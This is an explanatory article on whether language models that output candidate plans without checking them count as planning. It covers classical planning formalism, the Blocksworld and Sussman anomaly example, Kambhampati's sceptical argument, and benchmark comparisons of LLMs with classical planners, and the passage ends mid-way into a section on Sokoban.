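# Whether proposing plans without checking them counts as planning in AI systems

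## What a plan is and how it is checked

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out which actions to take, and in what order, to get from the current situation to a desired one. The field began in the 1960s with efforts to give a wheeled robot some autonomy, and its methods have since spread to logistics, space missions and video games. Recently, people have also started asking language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write plans.

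Suppose block C sits on block A, and blocks A and B stand on a table. Someone asks a chatbot how to build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. The chatbot replies with a numbered list of steps. Each step looks sensible, but nobody has checked whether it is still possible after the earlier steps, or whether the last step leaves the right tower standing. Some researchers say the chatbot has only proposed steps, because planning also requires establishing that they work. Others would say it has planned if such lists are reliably right, or if a suitable process inside the chatbot produced them. Still others point out that people rarely check a whole plan before starting, and fix it as they go.

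### Tasks and valid plans

Planning researchers had a precise vocabulary for such cases long before language models existed. The simplest branch of the field, classical planning, treats the world as a finite set of states and makes some strong simplifications: the planner can see the whole state, every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing moves unless an action moves it. A classical planning task, in the form that Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use, has five parts:

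- a set of states, *S*;
- a set of actions, *A*;
- a transition function, γ, which takes a state and an action and gives the state that results;
- an initial state, *s*₀;
- a set of goal states, *G*.

The transition function γ is partial, so it gives no result for some pairs of state and action. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* only if γ(*s*, *a*) exists; otherwise, it is impossible in that state. For a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, applying *a*₁ in *s*₀ gives *s*₁ = γ(*s*₀, *a*₁), applying *a*₂ in *s*₁ gives *s*₂, and so on up to *s*ₙ. The sequence is an executable plan if every action is applicable in the state where its turn comes, and a valid plan if *s*ₙ also belongs to *G*. A candidate plan is a proposed sequence whose validity has not yet been established.

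Checking only the end result can mislead. A list of steps can produce the right tower on paper and still be useless because one step pulls a block out from under another.

Writing out the transition function state by state is impractical for all but toy problems. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, count 45 million possible loading actions in a transport problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. Planners therefore use an action model, a compact description of what each kind of action requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). A state is a list of true facts. An action is applicable when all its preconditions are on the list, and carrying it out removes some facts and adds others. The format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 for its robot Shakey.

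Researchers usually write action models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which was proposed as a common standard in 1998. One file describes the actions, and another lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects candidate plans. The standard verifier for PDDL is a program called VAL, which began as a tool for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the entrants (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). VAL steps through a candidate plan action by action. If the plan fails, VAL can report where it failed and which preconditions did not hold there.

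### Three candidates for one tower

The three-block puzzle belongs to Blocksworld, the best-known test domain in the field. A single arm moves the blocks and can hold one at a time. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the arm is not holding it. The action model has four entries, given here as in the PDDL file that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues print:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
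|---|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X is clear; X is on the table; arm is empty | arm holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; arm is empty |
| put down X | arm holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; arm is empty | arm holds X |
| unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; arm is empty | arm holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; arm is empty |
| stack X on Y | arm holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; arm is empty | arm holds X; Y is clear |

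In the initial state, A and B are on the table, C is on A, B and C are clear, and the arm is empty. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

Candidate 1 begins with "pick up A", which requires A to be clear, but C is on top of it. The check can stop at this step because the candidate is not executable, whatever the remaining steps are.

Candidate 2 moves C out of the way and then puts A on B:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
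|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | arm holds C; A and B on the table, both clear |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table, all clear; arm empty |
| 3 | pick up A | arm holds A; B and C on the table, both clear |
| 4 | stack A on B | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; arm empty |

Every action was applicable when its turn came, so the plan is executable. But it is not valid, because B ends up on the table and the goal requires it to be on C.

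Candidate 3 starts in the same way and then turns to B:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | arm holds C; A and B on the table, both clear |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table, all clear; arm empty |
| 3 | pick up B | arm holds B; A and C on the table, both clear |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; arm empty |
| 5 | pick up A | arm holds A; B on C; C on the table; B clear |
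| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear; arm empty |

Both halves of the goal hold in the last state, so this plan is valid.

Planning researchers call this small puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the 1970s. The goal has two halves, and whichever is finished first, the next move has to undo it. Putting A on B first leads to the same position as Candidate 2, with B stuck under A. If B instead goes onto C straight from the initial state, the result is a tower of B on C on A, with the block that has to go on top at the bottom. Some planners of the early 1970s, which dealt with one half of a goal at a time, had trouble with this problem.

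Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave 40 solvable tasks from five domains to four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper version of each), tried six prompting methods, and checked every answer with VAL. The most common failure was an inapplicable action, which appeared in 46% to 64% of plans, depending on the prompting method. Only 2.5% to 9% were executable but missed the goal. That range somewhat understates how often the models' plans would miss the goal, because a plan that fails at an inapplicable action is never tested against the goal. The models are also now older, and the researchers deliberately excluded any trained for long reasoning.

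### Sound, complete and shortest

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. Either property is easy to achieve alone, but achieving both is hard. A program that refuses every request is sound because it never returns a bad plan. The three blocks allow 18 actions (three pick-ups, three put-downs, six ways to unstack and six to stack), which makes about 34 million sequences of six. A program that printed them all would be complete for this task, since its output would include Candidate 3, but it would not be sound, since every other sequence is invalid. Simple forward search, which tries out applicable actions from the initial state onwards, has both properties, as Aiello and Georgievski note, but it can be very slow. In general, deciding whether a classical task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general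 method for problems in that class. By contrast, checking a given candidate takes one pass through its steps.

Some tasks have no valid plan. For example, no sequence of actions can put block A on block B and B on A at the same time. A complete planner that has searched every state in a finite set without finding a plan can establish with certainty that none exists. The four models in the experiment with VAL were allowed to declare a task unsolvable, and they did so in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks.

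A verifier can also be sound, meaning that it never accepts a plan that is invalid according to its action model. But the model may leave things out. The Blocksworld model, for example, contains no slippery blocks. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides, warns that an action model is unlikely to match the actor's surroundings perfectly. His examples include a gripper slipping on a doorknob, a door turning out to be locked, and somebody else moving the object. The verifier itself can also have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found flawed plans that VAL accepted as correct. They wrote a replacement and proved by machine that it is correct relative to their own formalization of PDDL.

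A valid plan need not be a good one. For example, a plan could carry out Candidate 2, take A off B again, put it down, and finish with the last four steps of Candidate 3. All ten actions would be legal, and they would build the right tower. Nau calls a solution shortest if no other has fewer actions, and optimal if no other has a lower cost. The shortest plan for the three blocks has six actions, because every block has to move at least once and each move takes two actions.

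Most tests of language models require only a valid plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) uses that standard because language models aren't guaranteed to find the best plan. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves Blocksworld tasks by putting every block on the table and building from scratch. With the three blocks, this method happens to give the shortest plan. If B had started on C, with A beside them, it would have taken six actions instead of the two needed.

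### How a language model writes a plan

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, and a program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates the steps of a plan in the same way. Unlike VAL, this loop keeps no table of preconditions or list of current facts. The model's internal activity may or may not do something equivalent, and finding out requires experiments on that activity.

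In the talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024), one of the chief sceptics, argues that because a model takes constant time per token, it answers a question that no algorithm can settle as quickly as a trivial one, with no guarantee that either answer is correct. A classical planner, a program that searches over a formal action model, generally takes longer when there is more to search.

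Reasoning models complicate the argument because their developers train them to write a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. Each token still takes constant time, but the number of tokens varies. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names in their tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. In a trace, a model can try out a step, describe the resulting state, and go back. It can write a line such as "C is now on the table, so A is clear", which is what a verifier would compute. But the model generates that line token by token, like the rest of its text, and the line can be false.

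Results have changed greatly in a short time. In his talk, Kambhampati cited language models' failures on the three-block puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues later set Blocksworld tasks with as many as 477 blocks, some needing plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45, and the best of three classical planners solved 29. Soundness in that experiment came from checking every plan with VAL and discarding those it rejected. The model alone guarantees neither soundness nor completeness.

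### Two words with two meanings each

Specialists disagree on what a plan is. Aiello and Georgievski count a sequence of actions as a plan for a task only if every action is applicable and the final state satisfies the goal. Nau calls any sequence of actions a plan and keeps the word "solution" for one that reaches the goal. The list that begins by grabbing the covered block is therefore a plan under Nau's definition but not under Aiello and Georgievski's. Abdulaziz and Lammich hedge by writing "(candidate) plans". Everyday usage varies too. People talk about plans that failed, but they also say "now we have a plan" when they have found something that will work.

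The word "planning" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean the activity of considering actions and thinking ahead to their results. It can also mean success at solving a problem, as when researchers score a planner by how many tasks it solves, regardless of how it solves them. Aiello and Georgievski describe planning as the general process of going from a problem to its solution, which has something of both senses. A couple who spend an evening planning a trip have done the activity even if the trip fails, while someone might succeed with hardly any of the activity by copying the six steps of Candidate 3 from an old textbook.

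Checking a sequence of actions changes what people know about it but doesn't change the sequence. Candidate 3 was valid before VAL or anyone else checked it. If "plan" means a solution, a chatbot that prints those six lines has written a plan even if nobody has checked it. If "plan" means a proposal, the chatbot would have written a plan whichever lines it printed. Neither definition is enough to determine whether the chatbot was planning.

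## The view that planning requires checking

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, would say that the chatbot was not planning, even if it happened to print the six right steps. His background is in planning programs, and his group began testing language models on planning problems in 2022. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper whose subtitle begins "LLMs Can't Plan" (an LLM is a large language model), make most of the case. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, adds a step about lucky guesses. Together the two papers give roughly this argument:

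1. Planning takes knowledge of actions, and it also takes assembling that knowledge into an executable plan whose subgoals don't get in each other's way.
2. Language models supply the knowledge, through a process that Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.
3. Approximate retrieval does not assemble plans, except where the problem nearly matches one in the training text.
4. Someone who guesses a correct plan has not planned unless they are able to establish that it is correct.
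5. Language models cannot establish this, because they judge solutions no better than they produce them.

So a language model does not plan by itself. It proposes candidate plans, and something else has to check them.

This list contains two arguments. Premises 1 to 3 are about where plans come from, and they imply that language models should do badly on any problem where a plan must actually be assembled. Premises 4 and 5 would apply even to a model that produced the right plan every time. High scores are therefore a problem for the first argument, but anyone who accepts premise 4 can dismiss them.

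### Wedding plans

The knowledge in premise 1 covers what each action requires and changes, the standard methods for common tasks, and plans that worked before. The three-block puzzle needs very little of this knowledge, since it has only four kinds of action. The puzzle is hard only because the two halves of the goal interfere with each other, which makes it difficult to assemble the actions into a plan.

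Kambhampati and colleagues think people overlook the work of assembling steps into a workable plan because they often ask chatbots for abstract plans, such as "wedding plans", that nobody intends to carry out as written. A chatbot might tell a couple to choose a date, book a venue, hire a caterer and a band, and send invitations. The list is sensible and may remind them of something they forgot. But the venue may be free only on a weekend when the band is away, and its deposit may use up the money for the caterer. The couple still has to resolve these conflicts. Similarly, in 2023 *The New York Times* reported on many travel guidebooks that were mostly extracted from language models. Buyers mistook the books for usable plans and were disappointed when they relied on them.

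The paper finds the same confusion in published research. Some studies that credited language models with planning used tasks with a single subgoal, or tasks in a forgiving world where mistakes do little harm. In others, people repeatedly prompted the model until it had resolved the conflicts. When the group relaxed the action models in its own test problems so that actions no longer interfered with each other, language models produced executable plans more often. Interactions between actions evidently caused some of the failures, but this doesn't show that the models did no assembly at all, because removing interactions makes a problem easier for any planner.

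### Approximate retrieval

According to Kambhampati, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. The model may therefore fail to reproduce even an answer it has seen many times. It also mixes material from different places, which explains both its inventiveness and its made-up facts. He compares it to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking, whereas planning belongs to the slow, deliberate System 2.

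Retrieval and reasoning are hard to tell apart from a system's answers alone. Kambhampati's example is the job interview question about why manhole covers are round. When interviewers first asked it, a good answer may have revealed something about how the candidate thought, but today it mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Language models have been trained on far more of these lists than any person has read, so a correct answer from one is weak evidence of whether it reasoned or retrieved.

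Premise 4 applies here. Kambhampati does not object to shortcuts, and he points out that the mathematician George Pólya wrote a book about them. But he counts a hunch as reasoning only if whoever has it can "establish from first principles" that it is correct.

Kambhampati requires a planner to be able to check its plans, which is a weaker condition than the slogan "planning requires checking" suggests. A builder who sees at a glance how to stack the blocks, and could justify every step if asked, passes his test without having checked anything. Much then depends on premise 5, the claim that language models lack this ability. His main evidence in 2024 was two studies by his own group, one on plans and one on constraint puzzles, in which models made many mistakes when judging solutions.

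In the position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues also make an argument that needs no experiments. A model takes constant time to produce each token, so they conclude that it can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. This argument is convincing for one-word answers.

The constant-time argument is less convincing for a plan written out step by step. Finding a plan may take an enormous search, but checking whether one Blocksworld action is applicable means looking up at most three facts. A fixed amount of computation could be enough for that, provided the model had kept track of the facts. Constant time therefore rules out solving every planning problem in one step, but not writing a plan whose steps are each justified as they are written. In a footnote, the paper sets step-by-step text aside because it changes the prompt or the training. That reply became much weaker later in 2024, when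 companies began to release reasoning models.

### The renamed blocks

To test this, Kambhampati's group built PlanBench, a set of problems based on the kinds of domains used in the International Planning Competition. PlanBench marks answers with planning software, whereas earlier studies had often relied on someone's opinion of whether a plan looked good.

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, wrote valid plans about 12% of the time on average across the domains. It did better on Blocksworld, solving 206 of 600 problems (34.3%) when the prompt included one worked example. The 2024 argument used these figures as its evidence, though they are now out of date.

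A score of one in three is far better than random guessing would achieve, even with only three blocks, but a system that had mastered the four rules ought to get most small problems right. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on the many discussions of stacking blocks in its training text, and they devised a way to test this.

Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but changes the words, so "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The valid plan for the three blocks now begins "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B". The prompt still explains what every action requires and changes, so it contains everything needed for the solution. A classical planner only compares symbols, so it would run exactly the same search with the new names, but a system that relies on resemblance to familiar text has much less information it can use.

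With a worked example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems but 4.3% of the renamed ones, or 26 out of 600. Without the example, it solved one renamed problem. Claude 3 Opus, a newer model from Anthropic, was much better than GPT-4 at the ordinary problems, but the improvement did not carry over to the renamed ones. Without an example, it solved 356 of the ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones.

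This is strong evidence that the models depended on familiar wording. Whether it also shows that they weren't planning is less clear, because the words "pick up" carry information, such as the fact that a hand is full afterwards, and "attack" is misleading. People depend on wording too. In a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail when the cards show letters and numbers, but many succeed when the same puzzle is about catching underage drinkers. Those who solve the drinking version are presumably reasoning, but their ability is narrower than it looks, and the same goes for GPT-4.

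If sceptics treat failure on renamed problems as evidence of retrieval, they should also treat success on them as evidence of something more than retrieval, unless the training text included renamed problems.

### Clever Hans and the helpful user

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans could answer only when the questioner knew the answer. The horse was watching the questioners, who unknowingly tensed up and then relaxed when it reached the right number.

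Kambhampati thinks that people who repeatedly prompt chatbots for plans risk fooling themselves in the same way. Suppose a chatbot offers a plan, and the user objects that block A is covered. It offers a second plan, and the user points out that B is still on the table. It offers a third, and the user is impressed. But the user did all the checking and decided when to stop. Even asking "are you sure?" hints that the answer is wrong if the user asks it only after wrong answers. The method also fails when the user can't tell a good plan from a bad one, which is when help with planning would be most useful.

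VAL, the standard plan-checking program, could have made the same two objections. Kambhampati's own proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs a language model with verifiers that check plans automatically. The exchange might look almost identical, but VAL needs only the rules of the domain, not a solution, and it is obvious afterwards that the assurance came from VAL. The Clever Hans objection is about who deserves the credit, and it gives good reason to say that the user and the chatbot solved the puzzle together. It leaves open how much of the planning the chatbot did, since somebody still had to think of putting B on C before touching A.

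In the position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues make a related complaint about agents, which are systems that let a language model take actions such as calling outside software. They say that enthusiasm for agents comes from confusing acting with planning. A model's ability to trigger actions doesn't ensure that a series of them will achieve the intended goal. For example, an agent could successfully book a non-refundable flight and only then find out that the traveller needs a visa that takes two months.

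Checking a plan before acting matters more when moves can't be undone. The arm in Blocksworld can undo any move, so an agent may still reach its goal by trial and error. In Sokoban, a video game about pushing crates around a warehouse, a single push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish, so an agent can't rely on trial and error instead of thinking ahead.

### Variation, evaluation, retention

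Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through trial and reward), makes a broader version of the argument. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a speech in which he says discovery requires producing different options, evaluating them, and keeping and building on the ones that work. He finds this pattern in evolution, the scientific method, reinforcement learning, search and planning.

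Sutton says that ordinary generative AI produces variations but doesn't evaluate them. It can produce a new idea by accident, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost." He illustrates this with an old joke about research whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good.

Sutton requires much less than a proof. He counts it as evaluation when a person picks the best of several generated pictures, when a program runs successfully, or when a simulated game gives a high reward. One of his examples of a system capable of true discovery is the Go program AlphaGo, which judged moves by estimating the chance of winning and could be wrong. His argument therefore supports the idea that planning needs some kind of test, but not that the test must be infallible.

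Sutton's argument is also narrower than it may seem. It concerns finding new things, and he accepts that imitation is useful where novelty isn't the aim. Planning an ordinary wedding, for example, doesn't require a discovery. He also criticizes only models that don't evaluate their output while they run, and exempts those with added search, verifiers or tools. He lists Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code among the systems that can make true discoveries, because code either passes its tests or fails them. As of 2026, many of the systems that people ask to plan have additions of this kind.

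The three-part scheme is older than modern AI. *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, by the psychologist Donald Campbell (1960), argues that every real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving those selected. Campbell called the variations "blind" because they are produced without advance knowledge of which will succeed. He applied the scheme to thinking. A person with a problem, such as someone working through the three-block puzzle with closed eyes, tries out actions on a mental stand-in for the world and picks one using a mental standard that stands in for real success.

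A language model's proposals are far from blind. Even GPT-4 produced valid Blocksworld plans vastly more often than chance. Campbell argued that in cases like this, a shortcut past trial and error contains knowledge that had to be gained through earlier trial and error. An expert who goes straight to a good move relies on past selection. On this view, a good first guess doesn't show that selection is unnecessary, because the selection may have happened long before the guess.

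Philosophers of science drew a similar distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it, which Hans Reichenbach gave its usual name in 1938. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was no reason to believe or doubt the structure, so chemists had to settle the question with evidence. In the same way, a candidate plan's validity does not depend on whether it came from a search, a textbook or a guess.

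The Kekulé example helps the sceptics because it shows how large the gap can be between having an idea and knowing that it is right. But nobody denies that Kekulé was doing chemistry, even though other people did much of the testing. If planning is like chemistry, one party can propose plans and another can check them, and both take part in planning. Kambhampati could accept this as a description of a language model working with a verifier, but it is harder to reconcile with the flat statement that the language model isn't planning.

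### Three claims in one slogan

"Planning requires checking" can mean at least three things:

- **Valid output:** what comes out must be a valid plan.
- **A check:** the process must include some test of whether the plan works.
- **A guarantee:** the system must be sound.

They come apart in simple cases:

| Case | Valid output | A check | A guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies Candidate 3 from a textbook | yes | no | no |
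| Someone goes through each step mentally but misses a mistake | no | yes | no |
| A program makes up random sequences until a sound verifier accepts one | yes | yes | yes |
| A classical planner runs a forward search | yes | yes | yes |

Premise 1, about knowledge and assembly, supports the demand for valid output, because a plan whose subgoals clash will fail. But assembling a plan correctly doesn't always involve testing it. Anyone who solves Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and building from scratch gets valid plans without testing them, because a single argument shows that the method works in every case. The PlanBench scores also concern valid output, and GPT-4's 12% was a serious problem however one defines planning.

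Only premise 4, about lucky guesses, supports the demand for a check, and strictly it supports only a demand for the ability to check. Kambhampati mostly treats the premise as obvious. The example of the person with the textbook gives a better defence. If someone moves one block before the start, the printed plan may no longer work, and a person who can only copy it won't be able to tell. A person who can check will see which step fails and can start repairing the plan there. That seems a good reason to care about the ability, even when nobody uses it. It also explains why the classical planner counts as a checker even though it never inspects a finished candidate, since it tests each action before adding it.

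None of the premises supports the demand for a guarantee that a plan is correct. The constant-time argument helps to show that language models don't offer one, but this matters here only if planning requires one, and people plan all the time without one. The position paper itself describes NASA mission planning as typical of real-world planning. Kambhampati and colleagues write that the human and automated reviewers there can at best certify that they have no objection from their own point of view. If that is planning, a guarantee can't be part of the definition, though a sensible person might insist on one before sending the plan to a spacecraft.

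### After the reasoning models

New results soon weakened the argument about assembly. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) report that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 had solved one in 600 of the renamed problems. They call the new models "a clear step up" and are especially impressed by their results on the renamed problems. A year earlier, the same group had written that language models could not generate executable plans on their own.

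They describe the models as "better generators" and do not conclude that the models have started to plan. The models' guesses are right more often, but guaranteeing a correct answer still requires an outside verifier. They also do not accept that a longer reasoning trace means a model is matching its effort to the problem, and they point out that answers varied in length even with the original ChatGPT.

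The paper attributes the better scores to training. To make R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, developers had a language model write many attempts at problems whose answers a program could check. Training then made attempts like the successful ones more likely. The paper describes this as partly compiling the verifier's signal into the generator. It also quotes a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generating part.

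If this is right, there has been a check, but it took place during training and on other problems. Kambhampati had already dismissed a similar idea in a 2024 essay, where he wrote that training a model on solved planning problems only turns planning into memory. Campbell's account treats the skill more favourably, as stored-up selection. Still, a student who has practised with an answer key will do better in an exam without being able to tell which of their new answers are right. The models of early 2025 had this weakness. When Kambhampati and colleagues gave them problems with no solution, the models often wrote impossible plans and added elaborate, false explanations of why they worked, errors that a planner able to check its own steps should have noticed.

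Kambhampati also doubts that the check now happens in the reasoning trace, where a model can write that a block is clear before moving it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which his lab replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. In that case, the right answers did not come from what looked like checking. All the researchers the magazine interviewed acknowledged that such findings, particularly those from small open models, may not hold for the most advanced models.

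By the summer of 2026, Kambhampati was telling Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times", and he did not deny that a reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. He still calls the process approximate retrieval, but now places it "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He also describes models as "stitching together" a plausible result that can then be verified. This concedes more than it may seem to, because the 2024 argument was that retrieval leaves out the part of planning that puts pieces of knowledge together. If retrieval can also stitch, premise 3 is in doubt, and the case against language models has to rest on premises 4 and 5.

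The 2025 paper says it is still unclear whether reasoning models have moved beyond retrieval. In the abstract of his talk for Harvey Mudd College's *CS Colloquium*, Kambhampati asks whether they are "costly Rube Goldberg reasoning machines" or the beginning of something much more general.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, has less patience with the question and would rather talk about what the models can do than how they do it. When Quanta Magazine asked him whether a proof-checking program such as Lean had helped with the mathematical result, he answered that the model reasons as a human would, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean." This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a guarantee or an outside verifier. But it doesn't answer those who only demand a check, because mathematicians who don't use Lean still check their proofs for mistakes.

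## The view that reliably producing valid plans is enough

Bubeck would rather judge models by what they can do, which suggests a definition of planning. A system can plan if it reliably produces valid plans for new tasks in many different domains, however it does so. Producing one valid plan, such as by copying Candidate 3 from a textbook, isn't enough. This definition is still less demanding than Kambhampati's, because the system need not be able to show that its plans work.

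Planning researchers have long judged their own programs in much this way. Entrants at the International Planning Competition work in very different ways. Some search forwards from the initial state, while others translate the whole task into a logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver. The organisers count the tasks each program solves (some tracks also reward speed or short plans), and they don't disqualify a program for using an unusual method. It would be odd to consider a program's inner workings only when it is a language model.

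People often judge human planners by the same standard. A dispatcher whose lorries always arrive on time can plan routes, even if she can't explain how she finds them. Kambhampati would ask whether she could show that a route works before anyone drives it, though her employer probably wouldn't.

In 2023 this view counted heavily against language models, since GPT-4 failed most of the PlanBench problems. If it favours them now, that is because their scores have changed.

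### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues tested whether language models reliably produce valid plans. They took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Each prompt contained the action model and the task in PDDL, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The researchers also ran three classical planners on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. These were LAMA, the usual baseline in earlier studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had both won tracks of the 2023 competition.

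Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227, GPT-5 205 and LAMA 204. The researchers then obfuscated the tasks by replacing every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner, and repeated the test.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
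| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift and its passengers) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (vehicles exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
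| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner. In Transport, Gemini solved four more tasks after the researchers scrambled the names than before. Scrambling is unlikely to make a task easier, so chance alone can apparently change a score by about that much. The lead also comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, two domains with very repetitive plans, where Gemini solved 89 of 90 tasks and Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner, solved 53. Scorpion Maidu led 181 to 156 in the other six domains. Running all three classical planners on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks.

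The view doesn't depend on Gemini outscoring Scorpion Maidu. Nobody doubts that Scorpion Maidu can plan, and if solving 234 tasks is enough to show this, then solving 245 is enough to show that Gemini can too. Anyone who says that only one of them can plan has to base the distinction on something other than the score.

The plans are also impressively long. Several ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift. A model with an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would get through 200 steps about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and through 1,729 steps about once in 35 million attempts. Even with a 0.1% chance of a mistake per step, it would complete the longer plan less than 20% of the time. GPT-5 must have kept very good track of the lift, or followed a routine regular enough to make tracking easy.

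Language models need far more computing resources than classical planners. The classical planners run on a single processor core and usually solve a task within seconds if they solve it at all. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to use a classical planner wherever someone has already written the action model, but it isn't a reason to deny that the language model can plan.

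### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, by way of o1

The same experiment included older models from OpenAI. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) solved 20, but none when the names were replaced with random strings. GPT-5 (August 2025 version) solved 205, and 152 with the random strings. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning probably explains the improvement.

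The jump looks more sudden than it was, because GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model and o1-preview had already come out in 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), from Kambhampati's own group, tested o1-preview on PlanBench in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. It solved 52.8% of the problems in the version with misleading names. The researchers also tried a version with random strings, in case the misleading names had appeared in the training text, and o1-preview solved 37.3%.

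On small Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, o1-preview scored almost perfectly. It solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. GPT-5 later solved 21 of 45 tasks from a range that went up to 477 blocks. The two test sets are too different to compare exactly, but GPT-5 could clearly solve much larger problems.

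Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested nine models on 93 tasks from older competitions. The best two, o1 and the reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two tasks. The ordinary version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.1%. Models without reasoning training did so well in the lift domain that Goebel and Zips suspected the solutions had been memorized, but they couldn't test this because the tasks had been public for years.

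A good planner should also report when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small Blocksworld problems impossible by adding one more condition to each goal. The model identified 27 of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for 54. With random names, it identified only 16, and it also labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. This was still some progress, because earlier models had almost never labelled any problem impossible, rightly or wrongly.

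Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for valid plans, so their totals can't show whether newer models have got better at identifying tasks that have no solution. This matters if "reliably" has its usual meaning, because someone who asks for a route out of a flooded valley needs to be told if every road is closed.

### Sokoban in disguise

High scores on new tasks don't fully rule out retrieval. The tasks came from eight existing domains, and people have been writing about some of them for decades. A model might solve a new Sokoban puzzle by adapting text about Sokoban from its training data.

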